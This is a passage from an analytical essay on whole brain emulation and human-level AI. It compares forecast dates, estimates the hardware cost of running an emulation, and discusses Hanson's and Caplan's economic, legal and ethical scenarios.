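| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical occupations, at limited cost | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% chance) | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| **Human emulation** | | | | |
| Sandberg, version 1.2 | 2014 | One emulation running at normal speed | Emulation is feasible | 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064, 75% by 2080 |
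| Schons | 2026 | A generic emulation | Success with a small brain first | Late 2040s if all goes well, perhaps 20–50 years later |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | August–October 2024 | An emulation that behaves like the brain it copied | None | 10% by 2075, 50% by 2125, 90% by 2200 |

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to subtract one forecast date from the other. The next table uses 2028 for Lifland and colleagues, who give roughly even odds by the start of that year, and 2048 for Schons's optimistic case.

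| | Emulation in 2048 (Schons, optimistic) | Emulation in 2064 (Sandberg) | Emulation in 2125 (neuroscientists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) | +20 years | +36 years | +97 years |
| AI in 2033 (Metaculus) | +15 years | +31 years | +92 years |
| AI in 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | −2 years | +14 years | +75 years |

Only one of the nine gaps is shorter than ten years, the one between the latest AI date and the earliest emulation date. Someone who thinks that AI is overhyped and that brain research mainly lacks money could consistently accept both dates. But the recent record of AI forecasts counts against the view that AI is overhyped, and Schons calls the 2048 case optimistic.

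### The chance of arriving within ten years

Subtracting one forecast date from another hides how uncertain both are. Someone who expects emulation in 2064 may still think it has some chance of arriving in 2040. The illustrative calculation below accounts for that uncertainty, starting with the older version of Sandberg's model because people quote it often. It assumes that emulation is feasible and that its probability rises linearly between the published dates.

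Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2032. The two technologies then arrive together if the first emulation runs between 2022 and 2042. Nobody has built one yet, so the chance is simply the chance of emulation by 2042. That is two-sevenths of the way from 2040 (10%) to 2047 (25%):

10% + (2/7) × 15% ≈ 14%.

If AI arrives in 2050 instead, emulation has to arrive between 2040 and 2060 to come within ten years of it. The chance of emulation by 2060 is about 52%, and the chance that it arrives before 2040 is 10%, so the chance that it arrives between those dates is about 42%.

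So far, we have assumed that AI doesn't help to develop emulation. Now suppose that human-level AI has a 50% chance of delivering an emulation within ten years of when it arrives, whether or not researchers would have managed it without AI. If AI arrives in 2032, the chance that both routes fail by 2042 is 0.86 × 0.5, or 43%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%.

With the figures from version 1.2, the chance of emulation by 2042 falls to

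2.4% + (2/13) × 22.6% ≈ 6%.

The table shows the same calculation for each set of dates. The neuroscientists' column is based on the assumption that the chance of emulation rises steadily from zero in 2026 to 10% in 2075, which probably overstates the chance in the early years.

| Arrival of AI | Sandberg, older version | Sandberg, version 1.2 | Neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032, AI gives no help | 14% | 6% | 3% |
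| 2032, AI has a 50% chance of delivering an emulation | 57% | 53% | 52% |
| 2050, AI gives no help | 42% | 39% | 4% |
| 2050, AI has a 50% chance of delivering an emulation | 66% | 68% | 51% |

If AI comes early, the two technologies are unlikely to arrive together unless AI speeds up emulation. In version 1.2 of Sandberg's model, the odds improve as AI comes later, until about 2054. Even if AI arrives that year, the chance that the two coincide without AI speeding up emulation is only 41%, because the model spreads emulation's possible arrival dates over many decades. The experts' dates for AI are also spread out. Putting a quarter of the weight on 2039, half on 2050 and a quarter on 2065 gives about a one-in-three chance.

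The two routes to emulation are probably not independent. If the brain's learning rules are unusually hard to discover, researchers will struggle with or without AI. This dependence makes little difference if AI arrives in 2032. With version 1.2, the combined chance would be 50% instead of 53% even if AI succeeded in every case where people would have succeeded alone. The dates may also be linked, since cheap computing would bring both technologies forward. Early AI would then be weak evidence that emulation will come early too.

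The 50% chance that AI delivers an emulation is invented, and the result depends mostly on it. A reasonable figure would be higher for superintelligence with a large budget than for human-level AI alone, and would allow for the possibility that nobody asks for an emulation. If AI arrives in 2032 and has a 10% chance of delivering an emulation within ten years, version 1.2 gives a 15% chance that the two arrive together. If AI instead has a 90% chance of delivering one in that time, the chance that they arrive together rises to 91%. By comparison, replacing Sandberg's dates with the neuroscientists', which puts the median emulation 61 years later, lowers the 53% in the table by only one or two percentage points.

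## What an emulation would cost to run beside an AI system

The first human emulation might be too expensive for anybody to use, so the technology could exist long before running an emulation is worth the price.

The cost of running an emulation depends on how much biological detail it needs, which nobody knows. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. About 15 current AI chips could reach the lowest figure, while the highest is far beyond any existing computer.

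Zanichelli and colleagues work through two examples within that range. One uses very simple neurons. The other divides each neuron into five electrical compartments, tracks the ion channels in each, and models synapses that weaken with use and recover over about a second. Neither includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form lasting memories. Both estimates also leave out the cost of fitting the model to data.

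### Counting the operations

In the detailed example, the computer updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. Each update takes about 345 operations for a neuron and eight for a synapse:

- neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The synapses account for 98% of the computation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so the emulation would need roughly 200,000 H100s.

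Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare the human brain with xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that can in theory perform over 10²⁰ operations a second. The memo on emulation and the AI transition points out that this rating counts special circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, which AI models use constantly but an emulation can't use for the brain's sparse, irregular connections. Without those circuits, Colossus would supply only about half the computing power the emulation needs.

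Even 200,000 chips would be too few with this method, because they would have to read every synapse's data from memory 10,000 times a second. At 16 bytes per synapse, that is 27 exabytes (27 million terabytes) a second, and an H100 can read only about three terabytes a second. The memo estimates that 400,000 to a million chips would be needed, even allowing for programming that avoids some of this traffic.

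### Computing only when neurons fire

Nearly all of those updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so a typical synapse receives a signal in only a few of the 10,000 steps each second. Between signals, the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the program can wait until the next signal arrives and then calculate all the decay at once. This takes about 100 operations per signal, so at one signal a second, each synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

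The saving for the whole brain is smaller because the detailed neurons change continuously, so the computer must still update them at every step. Simulating the synapses now takes only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but the neurons still take 3 × 10¹⁷. The total falls about 44-fold, and the neurons account for 95% of what remains. After allowing for plasticity and for delays in passing signals between chips, the memo estimates 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. About 4,500 to 15,000 H100s could do that much arithmetic.

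### Why memory becomes the limit

The chips must still store every synapse, including the idle ones. The memo allows 16 bytes for a synapse's strength, its target and its recent activity, and about 32 bytes once it includes plasticity. For 170 trillion synapses, this comes to roughly three to five petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory:

- 3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips
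- 5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

Yet the memo estimates 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as its central figure, because it assumes the data can be compressed. Storing some numbers less precisely reduces five petabytes to about 3.5. The central figure also assumes that modellers can delete enough of the weakest synapses to reach two petabytes, and the lowest figure assumes they can reach one.

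Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning. Later learning might have strengthened some of the weak synapses, so a pruned emulation could behave normally at first and then learn differently from the original person. Without pruning, the emulation would need about 44,000 to 63,000 chips, two to three times the memo's central figure.

The number of synapses is also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and about 164 trillion for the neocortex alone. An emulation with 1,000 trillion synapses would need about six times as much memory as one with 164 trillion.

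A recent simulation confirms the need for memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The model needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. Its synapses can't learn, so they need less data than an emulation's would.

In a smaller test, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 21.8% of the usual amount by regenerating each neuron's connections from a random seed whenever the neuron fires, instead of storing them. This works only because the simulated wiring is random and never changes, unlike a real person's. Another of their methods, a more compact index of the connections, cut memory use to 65% and might help a real emulation.

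### The price of an hour

The memo assumes each H100 rents for $2 an hour, so 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The table shows how the cost depends on compression, assuming the emulation runs at normal human speed.

| Compression | Memory needed | Chips | Cost per hour | Cost per year, running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy pruning (memo's low case) | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | $175 million |
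| Moderate pruning (memo's central case) | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | $350 million |
| Lower precision, no pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | $88,000 | $770 million |
| None | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | $125,000 | $1.1 billion |

The memo rounds the number of chips down in its first two cases. Two petabytes would really take 25,000 chips, at $50,000 an hour.

Buying a computer might be cheaper than renting one. The American supercomputer El Capitan has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold an uncompressed emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give about $600 million as a typical price for a supercomputer. Spread over five years, that is about $14,000 an hour, excluding electricity and staff.

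A senior knowledge worker costs an employer about $200 an hour, so an emulation in the memo's central case would cost 200 times as much. An emulated brain would presumably also need sleep and leisure. If it worked eight hours in every 24, each working hour would cost $120,000, unless the employer kept restarting it from a rested copy.

AI is cheaper still. A language model produces about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to write a 2,000-word document. At the $10–30 per million tokens that leading models cost when the memo was written, the document costs three to nine cents. An emulation that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, over a million times as much. If the model generated 100 times as much text while thinking and redrafting, the cost would still be under $10.

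The comparison is fair only for tasks that AI does as well as a person, and future AI may need more computing power than today's. The memo therefore also considers how many copies of an AI model the same hardware could run. With 8 to 16 chips per copy, 20,000 H100s could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading model. If a future model needed 100 chips per copy, the same hardware could still run 200 copies, and each copy could handle many conversations at once. An employer would have little reason to pay for an emulation unless the job required a human or a particular person.

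Emulations would also be scarce. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All of those chips together could run 2,000 emulated people, and 1% of them could run 20.

Pausing an emulation would save most of the money, but storing three to five petabytes would still cost $60,000–100,000 a month at the memo's cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte per month.

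### How fast an emulation could think

A faster emulation does more work per hour, which lowers the cost of each hour of thought. The memo puts the limit at about five times human speed. Each step of the calculation covers 100 microseconds of brain activity, so the chips have 100 microseconds to complete it at normal speed, 20 at five times normal speed, and 10 at ten times. With 20,000 chips, each one holds 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. That is too slow for ten times human speed, but at five times it leaves about nine microseconds to process synapses and exchange signals.

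Even five times human speed looks too fast given the memo's own figures for memory traffic. Whenever a signal reaches a synapse, the chip must read and rewrite about 64 bytes. At one signal a second for each of 170 trillion synapses, that is 11 petabytes a second. In theory 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes a second, but by the memo's estimate, scattered data would reduce that to 10–30% of the maximum, or 6–18 petabytes. The emulation would then run at between half and 1.7 times human speed. Pruning half the synapses would roughly double this, to between 1.1 and 3.3 times. At three times human speed, an hour of thought would still cost about $13,000.

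Existing simulations are slower. Schons attributes the Fudan model's speed, 1/120 of real time, mainly to chips waiting for messages from one another.

The emulations in Hanson's book typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, and at that speed each step would last a tenth of a microsecond. A message on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network, which is longer than ten steps.

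The time signals take to travel between distant neurons would help. In CerebroSim the average delay is 76 steps, and Feng and colleagues use it to send messages while the processors keep calculating. The memo's assumption that every chip must receive messages from all the others before each step is therefore too strict.

Moving the synapses' data is a bigger obstacle. At 1,000 times human speed, moving it would take 12 to 36 million H100s, or roughly 30–90% of the stock that is forecast for the end of 2026. Hanson was writing about a later economy with much cheaper parallel hardware, so this doesn't refute him. But his emulations would also need computers that keep memory much closer to the processors.

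### How long a thousandfold price cut would take

Cutting the price a thousandfold would lower it from $40,000 an hour to $40, well below the cost of a skilled worker. How long this takes depends on which part of a computer limits the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, over the long run, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth (how fast chips can read and write data) 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of connections between chips 1.4-fold.

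They also compare two supercomputers. Japan's Earth Simulator had ten terabytes of memory in 2004, and El Capitan had about 540 times as much in 2024. The table gives the years needed at each of these rates.

| Price cut | Processing speed | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Connections between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold, to $1,000 an hour | 7 | 12 | 16 | 22 |
| 200-fold, to $200 an hour | 10 | 17 | 23 | 31 |
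| 1,000-fold, to $40 an hour | 13 | 22 | 29 | 41 |

These rates measure performance, not price, so the table assumes that each generation of chip or supercomputer costs about the same as the last. Since memory is the main constraint, a thousandfold cut in cost would probably take 20 to 30 years, the same range that Moore's law gives at its best.

The price of running an emulation will fall whether or not anybody has built one. If the first one runs in 2048, Schons's optimistic date, hardware may already be about a thousand times cheaper, and the economic date could follow almost immediately. If advanced AI produces an emulation in 2034, eight years of improvement at the rate for memory capacity would have cut the price only about 12-fold, to $3,200 an hour. The delay between the technical and economic dates is therefore longest if AI arrives early and completes an emulation quickly, unless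 it also speeds up progress in chips.

Cheaper hardware would make emulations more competitive with human workers but not necessarily with AI, which would become cheaper too. To compete with AI, emulations would have to use the hardware more efficiently.

### Simpler neurons

Modellers could use a simpler model of each neuron. The simplest common type, used in Shiu's fly model, needs 4–40 operations per millisecond, compared with about 3,450 for the five-compartment version. However, it omits the behaviour of individual ion channels, some firing patterns such as bursts, and any computation in a neuron's branches.

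Using simpler neuron models would save much less money than the operation counts suggest. Synapses outnumber neurons by about 2,000 to one, so simplifying the neurons hardly reduces the memory needed. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest neurons would still need about 20,000 GPUs and one to three petabytes of memory, and that the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

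The simple model might also leave out something essential. If a realistic neuron model needs hundreds of compartments, processing could become the main limit again, and the price would rise.

### Specialised chips

Engineers can also put memory right beside the processors. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) tried this with four Graphcore chips designed for AI. They simulated the circuit under a square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. The simulation ran at 22.7 times real time, slightly faster than the previous record of 20.

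The model barely fit on the four chips. A human brain would need about 2.3 million such chips, based on its number of synapses. Adding chips does not guarantee more speed. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight, the simulation slowed to 15.6 times real speed.

Their chips used about 13 billionths of a joule to deliver one signal to one synapse, among the lowest figures reported. At one signal a second per synapse, emulating a human brain on them would use about 2,200 kilowatt-hours for each hour of thought. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $220, slightly more than the senior worker's whole hourly cost. Specialised chips would therefore have to become more efficient as well as cheaper to buy.

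Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, can save energy by working only when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest such systems, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and about 1,300 to match the number of synapses.

These chips also restrict what modellers can put on them. Intel's Loihi limits the precision of connection strengths, the length of delays and how a neuron can behave. Rounding off small changes in a synapse might erase some of what an emulation learns. Designers could build a chip around the correct rules once somebody knows them, but until then an inflexible chip is a risky investment.

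### Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation

The largest possible saving comes from distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate a larger model. Developers would run the full emulation in many situations, record what it does, and adjust the small network until it responds the same way.

The memo cites the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That would take about 15 H100s, at $30 an hour. An ordinary neural network can use the chips' special multiplication circuits, so a single chip might be enough, at $2 an hour. Carlsmith's figure doesn't show that anyone could find a network that matches the brain's cognitive work, or that it would resemble a particular person.

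How hard the small network is to train depends on what it can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, developers could record every signal passing between them and train a replacement for each region. If they can record only speech and movement, they will get far less information from each hour of running the emulation. A year of recordings at normal speed would cost $350 million in the memo's central case, though developers could spread that cost over every later copy.

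A network trained only on behaviour would be a simulation, not an emulation. The memo's author thinks developers could probably imitate the next few seconds of a person's responses at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident that they could imitate how the person's beliefs and memories change over months or years. Short-term imitation might be enough for an employer who wanted a document written, but not for someone who hoped to survive as software.

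Purpose-built AI will also probably remain cheaper than even a distilled emulation, according to the memo. Evolution had to build the brain out of living cells, and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A network that faithfully imitates a person would inherit some of that inefficiency. Developers could remove the parts they didn't need, but as they did, the emulation would gradually become brain-inspired AI.

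Checking the imitation would also be slow. To find out whether it still resembled the person after ten years of experience, developers would have to run the full emulation through ten years as well and compare the two. At three times human speed, this would take more than three years and cost over $1 billion. The emulated person would have to live through all of it, which the memo's author considers a serious moral concern.

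## Work and daily life with both technologies

How people would use emulations depends on whether AI can already do the same work when emulations arrive. If emulations come decades before human-level AI, they could take over most jobs. If they come decades after it, AI would already do most jobs, and people would want emulations for other reasons. If the two come within a few years of each other, governments would have to write rules for both at once.

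### If emulation comes well before AI

Hanson has worked out this case in the most detail. In his book, he assumes that other AI is less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, and that emulations are cheap. The economy he describes could not start if an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run, because running one would first have to cost less than hiring a skilled person.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether the world contains more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with nothing. She might agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living. The copy could also borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than the minimum she would accept, she has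 a reason to make more copies, and they compete for work until pay falls to that minimum.

Lawyers' wages could fall even if most lawyers refused to be emulated and copied. A few willing ones would be enough, provided they couldn't agree among themselves to keep wages up, because each could supply any number of workers. There would then be more lawyers than before, many of them copies of the same person, and many of the previous lawyers would be out of work. In trades that no emulation knows, investors could pay to train one and then copy it.

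Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs. Most of the pay would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. Talented workers would no longer earn more, since a brilliant worker costs no more to copy than an ordinary one. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he predicts that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, because lawyers would no longer cost more.

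A standard textbook formula shows what this does to people who own things. Let output Y depend on capital K (buildings, machines, land) and labour L:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

With these exponents, wages make up two-thirds of income, roughly their share in rich countries today. If copying multiplies labour by 1,000 before anyone has built more capital, output rises 100-fold, the wage falls to a tenth of its previous level, and the return on each unit of capital rises 100-fold. A biological worker who earned $60,000 in wages and $3,000 from investments would then earn $6,000 in wages and $300,000 from investments, while a worker with the same wage and no investments would earn only $6,000.

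Hanson therefore expects biological people to become something like retirees, living on capital and owning a shrinking share of fast-growing total wealth. He advises people to spread their savings widely because their ability to work may lose its value. For those without savings, he suggests that governments tax emulations and copying rather than ban them, and compensate the people who lose out. In a footnote, he admits that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if income is measured per copy.

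Emulations could build more capital, so it would not stay fixed for long. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives three reasons to expect very fast growth. Factories could produce workers much faster than parents and schools can. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. Computers would also improve faster as they were used more.

He bases his growth estimate on history. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry, so the two transitions sped up growth about 250-fold and 60-fold. He concludes that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so his figures support a slower range. An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a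 year, while one that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold.

### Objections to Hanson's economy

Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, published ten criticisms of the book on Econlib (2016). He calls the prediction that the economy would double monthly its "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning rules, scarce resources and any task that emulations do badly would hold growth back, and he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

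Two past transitions counter the claim that such fast growth is impossible, but they are weak evidence for any particular speed. The prediction that wages will fall does not depend on fast growth. If emulations are cheap to copy, wages fall further when capital grows slowly.

Caplan also thinks Hanson has misjudged who would be copied. He expects employers to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, and to own them. In another Econlib (2016) post, he describes an employer who makes a few dozen copies, threatens them with death to find out how much they can do, and then punishes every later copy that does less. *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes his estimate that at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong in that case.

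Hanson's fullest answer is *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that pain can force people to row a galley or pick cotton, but it is a poor way to get judgment, initiative or charm out of someone, and most jobs in the economy he describes are complex. He adds that even slave societies usually enslaved only a minority, and puts the share at about 10% in both the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the blogger Bradley Hansen objected that some of Hanson's historical statements were wrong. The figure for the South does look wrong, since enslaved people made up about a third of its population in 1860.

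The historical share may not matter much, because Hanson concedes that copies of a single enslaved worker could fill a whole sector of the economy. He also says low wages would leave owners little to gain, but at the top of his own range, a worker earns four times the running cost, so an owner could keep three-quarters of the earnings. In his 1994 essay, Hanson predicts that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", which gives Caplan some support on docility.

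Caplan's best point is that biological people would decide whom to copy and under what law, so the first emulations would not choose their own circumstances. Hanson's best point, about productivity, seems right for research or management. Neither point shows that the copies would all be free or all be enslaved, and an economy with both kinds seems at least as plausible.

Even without slavery, it may not be good to create huge numbers of people who earn barely enough to keep running. Hanson replies that poor emulations need not feel hunger, sickness or exhaustion, and could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. He adds that they would have chosen to make many poorer copies over one rich one, as parents choose children over luxuries, and that most would say their lives were worth living. Their saying so would be some evidence, but the sample is biased because people who found such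 a life unbearable would refuse to be copied.

Caplan and Hanson agree, according to Econlib, that humans would live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines would not. They disagree about how long this would last. Fast emulations would live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Caplan calculates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure in any calendar year would be about 40%. The calculation uses about 100 generations per year and treats the risk from each as independent, although a stable legal system might make all of them safe or all of them dangerous.

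Hanson calls human survival only a "reasonable hope". That hope depends on emulations using the same courts, banks and markets as humans, so that robbing humans would endanger the emulations' own property. For the same reason, he advises against banishing emulations to separate places or treating them as property. After a debate with Caplan, he commented on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at no more than 30%.

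### If AI comes well before emulation

The new workers need not be human for wages to fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the same reasoning to AI. If AI workers multiply much faster than factories, roads and other physical capital, each extra worker adds less output, and human wages crash. In this scenario, the upheaval Hanson describes could be over before anyone runs an emulation.

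An emulation would enter an economy where AI does most cognitive work for far less money. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson suggests that some human jobs might survive because rich customers want real people to serve and entertain them. But biological people could do most of those jobs more cheaply, and customers might not accept an emulation as a real person. Emulations would mainly have an advantage where somebody needs a particular human.

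The clearest case for running an emulation is a person who wants to go on living. They wouldn't need an employer, but someone would have to pay for the computing. If the price fell a thousandfold, to $40 an hour, running one emulation constantly would cost about $350,000 a year. Covering that from investments would take an endowment of about $7 million, assuming a 5% return after inflation.

Retired emulations might reduce their costs by running slowly. Hanson expects this to make retirement very cheap because he thinks cost is proportional to speed, but that would not hold for an emulation limited by memory. Even a paused brain is expensive to store at present prices, so memory would also have to become much cheaper.

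An emulation's right to keep a public office is less clear. A constitution may require that a judge or president be a living person, and scanning destroys the brain. Unless the law changed, a scanned judge would be legally dead and the post vacant, even if the emulation remembered the cases well. A legislature could decide that the emulation is the same judge, but it would then have to decide what happens if the emulation is copied. Letting the emulation advise a biological successor might be easier.

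Greater intelligence would not let an AI consent on a person's behalf. A good model might predict with 99% accuracy whether a woman would agree to publish her letters, but that prediction would not give anyone permission to publish them. Her emulation could answer from her own memories and values. Whether a court should accept that answer for her estate is a legal question, and a copy that had lived separately for 20 years would have a weaker claim to speak for her. One copy could not consent to an operation on another, just as one twin cannot consent for the other.

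Demand for emulations may be strongest in personal relationships. A widower who misses his wife may want the person who remembers their honeymoon, including the parts nobody wrote down, rather than an AI that is better at conversation. But the emulation would also have wishes. She might not want to spend the next century with him, and if the law treated her as his property, she could not leave.

These uses could support a small number of emulations for a long time without changing the economy much. They all require a personal emulation that learns. A generic emulation, which might be enough for the employers in Hanson's scenario, would have little purpose if AI already did the work.

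### If both come within a few years

If human-level AI appeared, improved, and finished a human emulation two or three years later, AI would also maintain the emulation. When the emulation had a memory problem, an AI system would find the faulty learning rule and propose a correction.

An AI that repairs an emulation might also change the person. If an edit removed someone's grief along with a fault in memory, they might approve of the result only because of the edit. A cautious rule would require prior consent and an unedited copy, which doubles the storage. The emulation would also have to trust an AI that could pause, alter or duplicate it, and early on there might be no human expert able to check the work.

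Some people would want emulation in order to keep taking part in decisions. An emulated minister running at three times human speed would get three days of thought for every calendar day. That could help with a treaty that AI systems had drafted overnight and that parliament must vote on within a week, but it would be almost useless in a market where AI systems bargain in seconds. If the price had fallen only to the $3,200 an hour suggested earlier for 2034, a day would cost about $77,000, so governments and large companies could afford a few emulations and hardly anyone else could afford one.

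The two technologies would also make each other harder to regulate. Some experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad warned that monitoring and shutdown procedures meant to keep AI safe could harm digital minds. A law letting inspectors stop any suspicious program without a warrant might be sensible for AI, but stopping an emulation would amount to an arrest. Lawmakers could exempt programs copied from humans, but AI developers would then have a reason to claim that their programs qualified. Courts would need records tracing each emulation back to a scan, and would have to decide how much a copy could be edited or compressed before it lost the exemption.

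Voting would also need new rules. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly, presumably because a candidate could copy supporters before an election. He considers weighting votes by how fast each emulation runs, which would require intrusive monitoring. Giving each scanned human one vote, divided among all their copies, would remove the reward for copying, but it would leave a copy that had become a very different person with almost no say.

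Haste makes all this worse. If the learning rules are the last obstacle, an AI-assisted breakthrough could leave legislatures with little warning.

### Copies, death and property

Copying a person produces two people with the same memories, who then diverge. Law and custom are based on the assumption that this never happens. In his 1994 essay, Hanson asks which copy should get the Christmas cards and which should be punished for a crime. He mentions the possibility of holding all the copies responsible and letting them insure one another against fines. That might deter crimes planned before copying, but it is much less fair to a copy that split off ten years before the offence.

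The simplest arrangement for ordinary life is in his story of the lawyer, where the two women agree beforehand who keeps the house and the marriage. The agreement would settle the legal questions, but both women would still love the same husband afterward.

Short-lived copies of emulations do most of the work in Hanson's economy. A copy made at the start of the day does a task that may take an hour, then ends or retires. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three because the employer does not pay for the copy's rest. Hanson expects emulations to regard the ending as forgetting a few hours, like a party at which they were too drunk to remember anything.

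People who accepted having a copy deleted after a day's work would copy themselves more, so the attitude would spread. But a person who agrees to this in the morning expects some version of themselves to survive, and by evening the copy facing deletion would lose a day of experience that no other version has. A decent rule might let the copy change its mind and be stored instead. If many copies did, deleting copies would save less.

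Hanson thinks emulations could afford to back themselves up every five minutes of experience, so an accident would erase only a few minutes of memory. They would more often die because they ran out of money, because the organization running their computers failed, or because their minds had become too inflexible to compete. He guesses that minds would reach that point within a few centuries of experience.

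Inheritance law assumes that people die once. If a scan counts as death, the heirs take the estate and the emulation has nothing. If it does not, the heirs may never inherit. Someone could avoid both problems by putting part of their wealth into a trust for the emulation and leaving the rest to the family. Copying complicates this arrangement. A trust of $10 million supports one person well, but split equally among 1,000 copies it gives each only $10,000. Lawmakers would probably have to fix each copy's share when that copy is made. Otherwise, any copy could reduce the others' shares by copying itself.

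Even a legally free emulation would run on a machine that somebody owns. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson lists four positions that a poor one might occupy:

- an illegal mind that hides from the authorities;
- a slave of its creator or owner;
- a free mind that rents its hardware and faces eviction if it can't pay;
- a free mind with debts, whose lender can repossess it.

An emulation evicted from the hardware it rents would stop having experiences, perhaps permanently, whereas a biological tenant would have to find somewhere else to sleep. A law could require landlords to store evicted emulations instead of deleting them, but somebody would have to pay for the storage.

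Theft is a worse danger because the original might never notice that a copy had been taken. Hanson expects emulations to fear this so much that some would prefer physical bodies with skulls built to destroy their contents if anyone broke in.

Access to emulation would be unequal at first under any of the three scenarios. The first scans will cost billions of dollars, so the first people emulated will be rich or chosen by someone rich. If emulations also compete for jobs, the early ones gain experience and a reputation before the rest arrive. Hanson suggests that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

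He concludes that delay would make this worse. Computers would keep improving while scanning is delayed, so the first emulations could run faster and copy themselves more cheaply. His argument depends on emulations competing for work. If AI already does the work, an early start is worth less, and the main inequality is in who gets to live longer.

### What the public might believe

How people treat emulations will depend partly on whether they think emulations are conscious. Caviola and Saad asked their experts about public opinion ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. They told respondents to assume that this mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so the answers are not forecasts about emulations. About 50 of the 67 participants answered the questions on belief, protection, rights and politics.

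| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citizens who will believe that digital minds exist | 60% | 62.5% |
| Share who will want basic protection from harm for them | 50% | 51.7% |
| Share who will want civil rights for them, such as self-ownership | 30% | 32.3% |
| Chance that their rights will be a top-five contentious issue in US politics | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 of them will demand legal protection | 80% | 68.8% |
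| Chance that at least 10,000 of them will demand civil rights | 70% | 57.4% |

Only a tenth of respondents expected most citizens to support civil rights for digital minds. Respondents also thought the public would badly underestimate how much these minds could benefit or suffer. Several compared digital minds to farm animals, whose treatment many people condemn while still buying meat.

Caplan expects even less sympathy for emulations. On Econlib (2016), he predicts that people would treat them worse than most mammals, and more like video game characters, once they remembered there was a machine underneath. He may be right about strangers, but an emulation could phone its sister and talk about their childhood, and respondents to the survey named emotional attachment as one reason people might believe in digital minds. People would find it harder to sympathize with a machine-learning system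 trained to deny having feelings.

The order of arrival also affects how the law treats each technology. If AI comes first and governments spend 20 years treating every program as property, emulations will have to win an exception. If the public has already accepted some AI systems as minds, part of the law that emulations need may already exist. If emulations come first, governments could make the exception for them, and later AI might have to prove that it resembles a person.

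### Imitations of particular people

Language models can already provide some of what people want from an emulation. Companies and researchers can give a model someone's messages, recordings or interview answers and have it respond as that person might. This is simulation, and its quality varies a good deal with the task.

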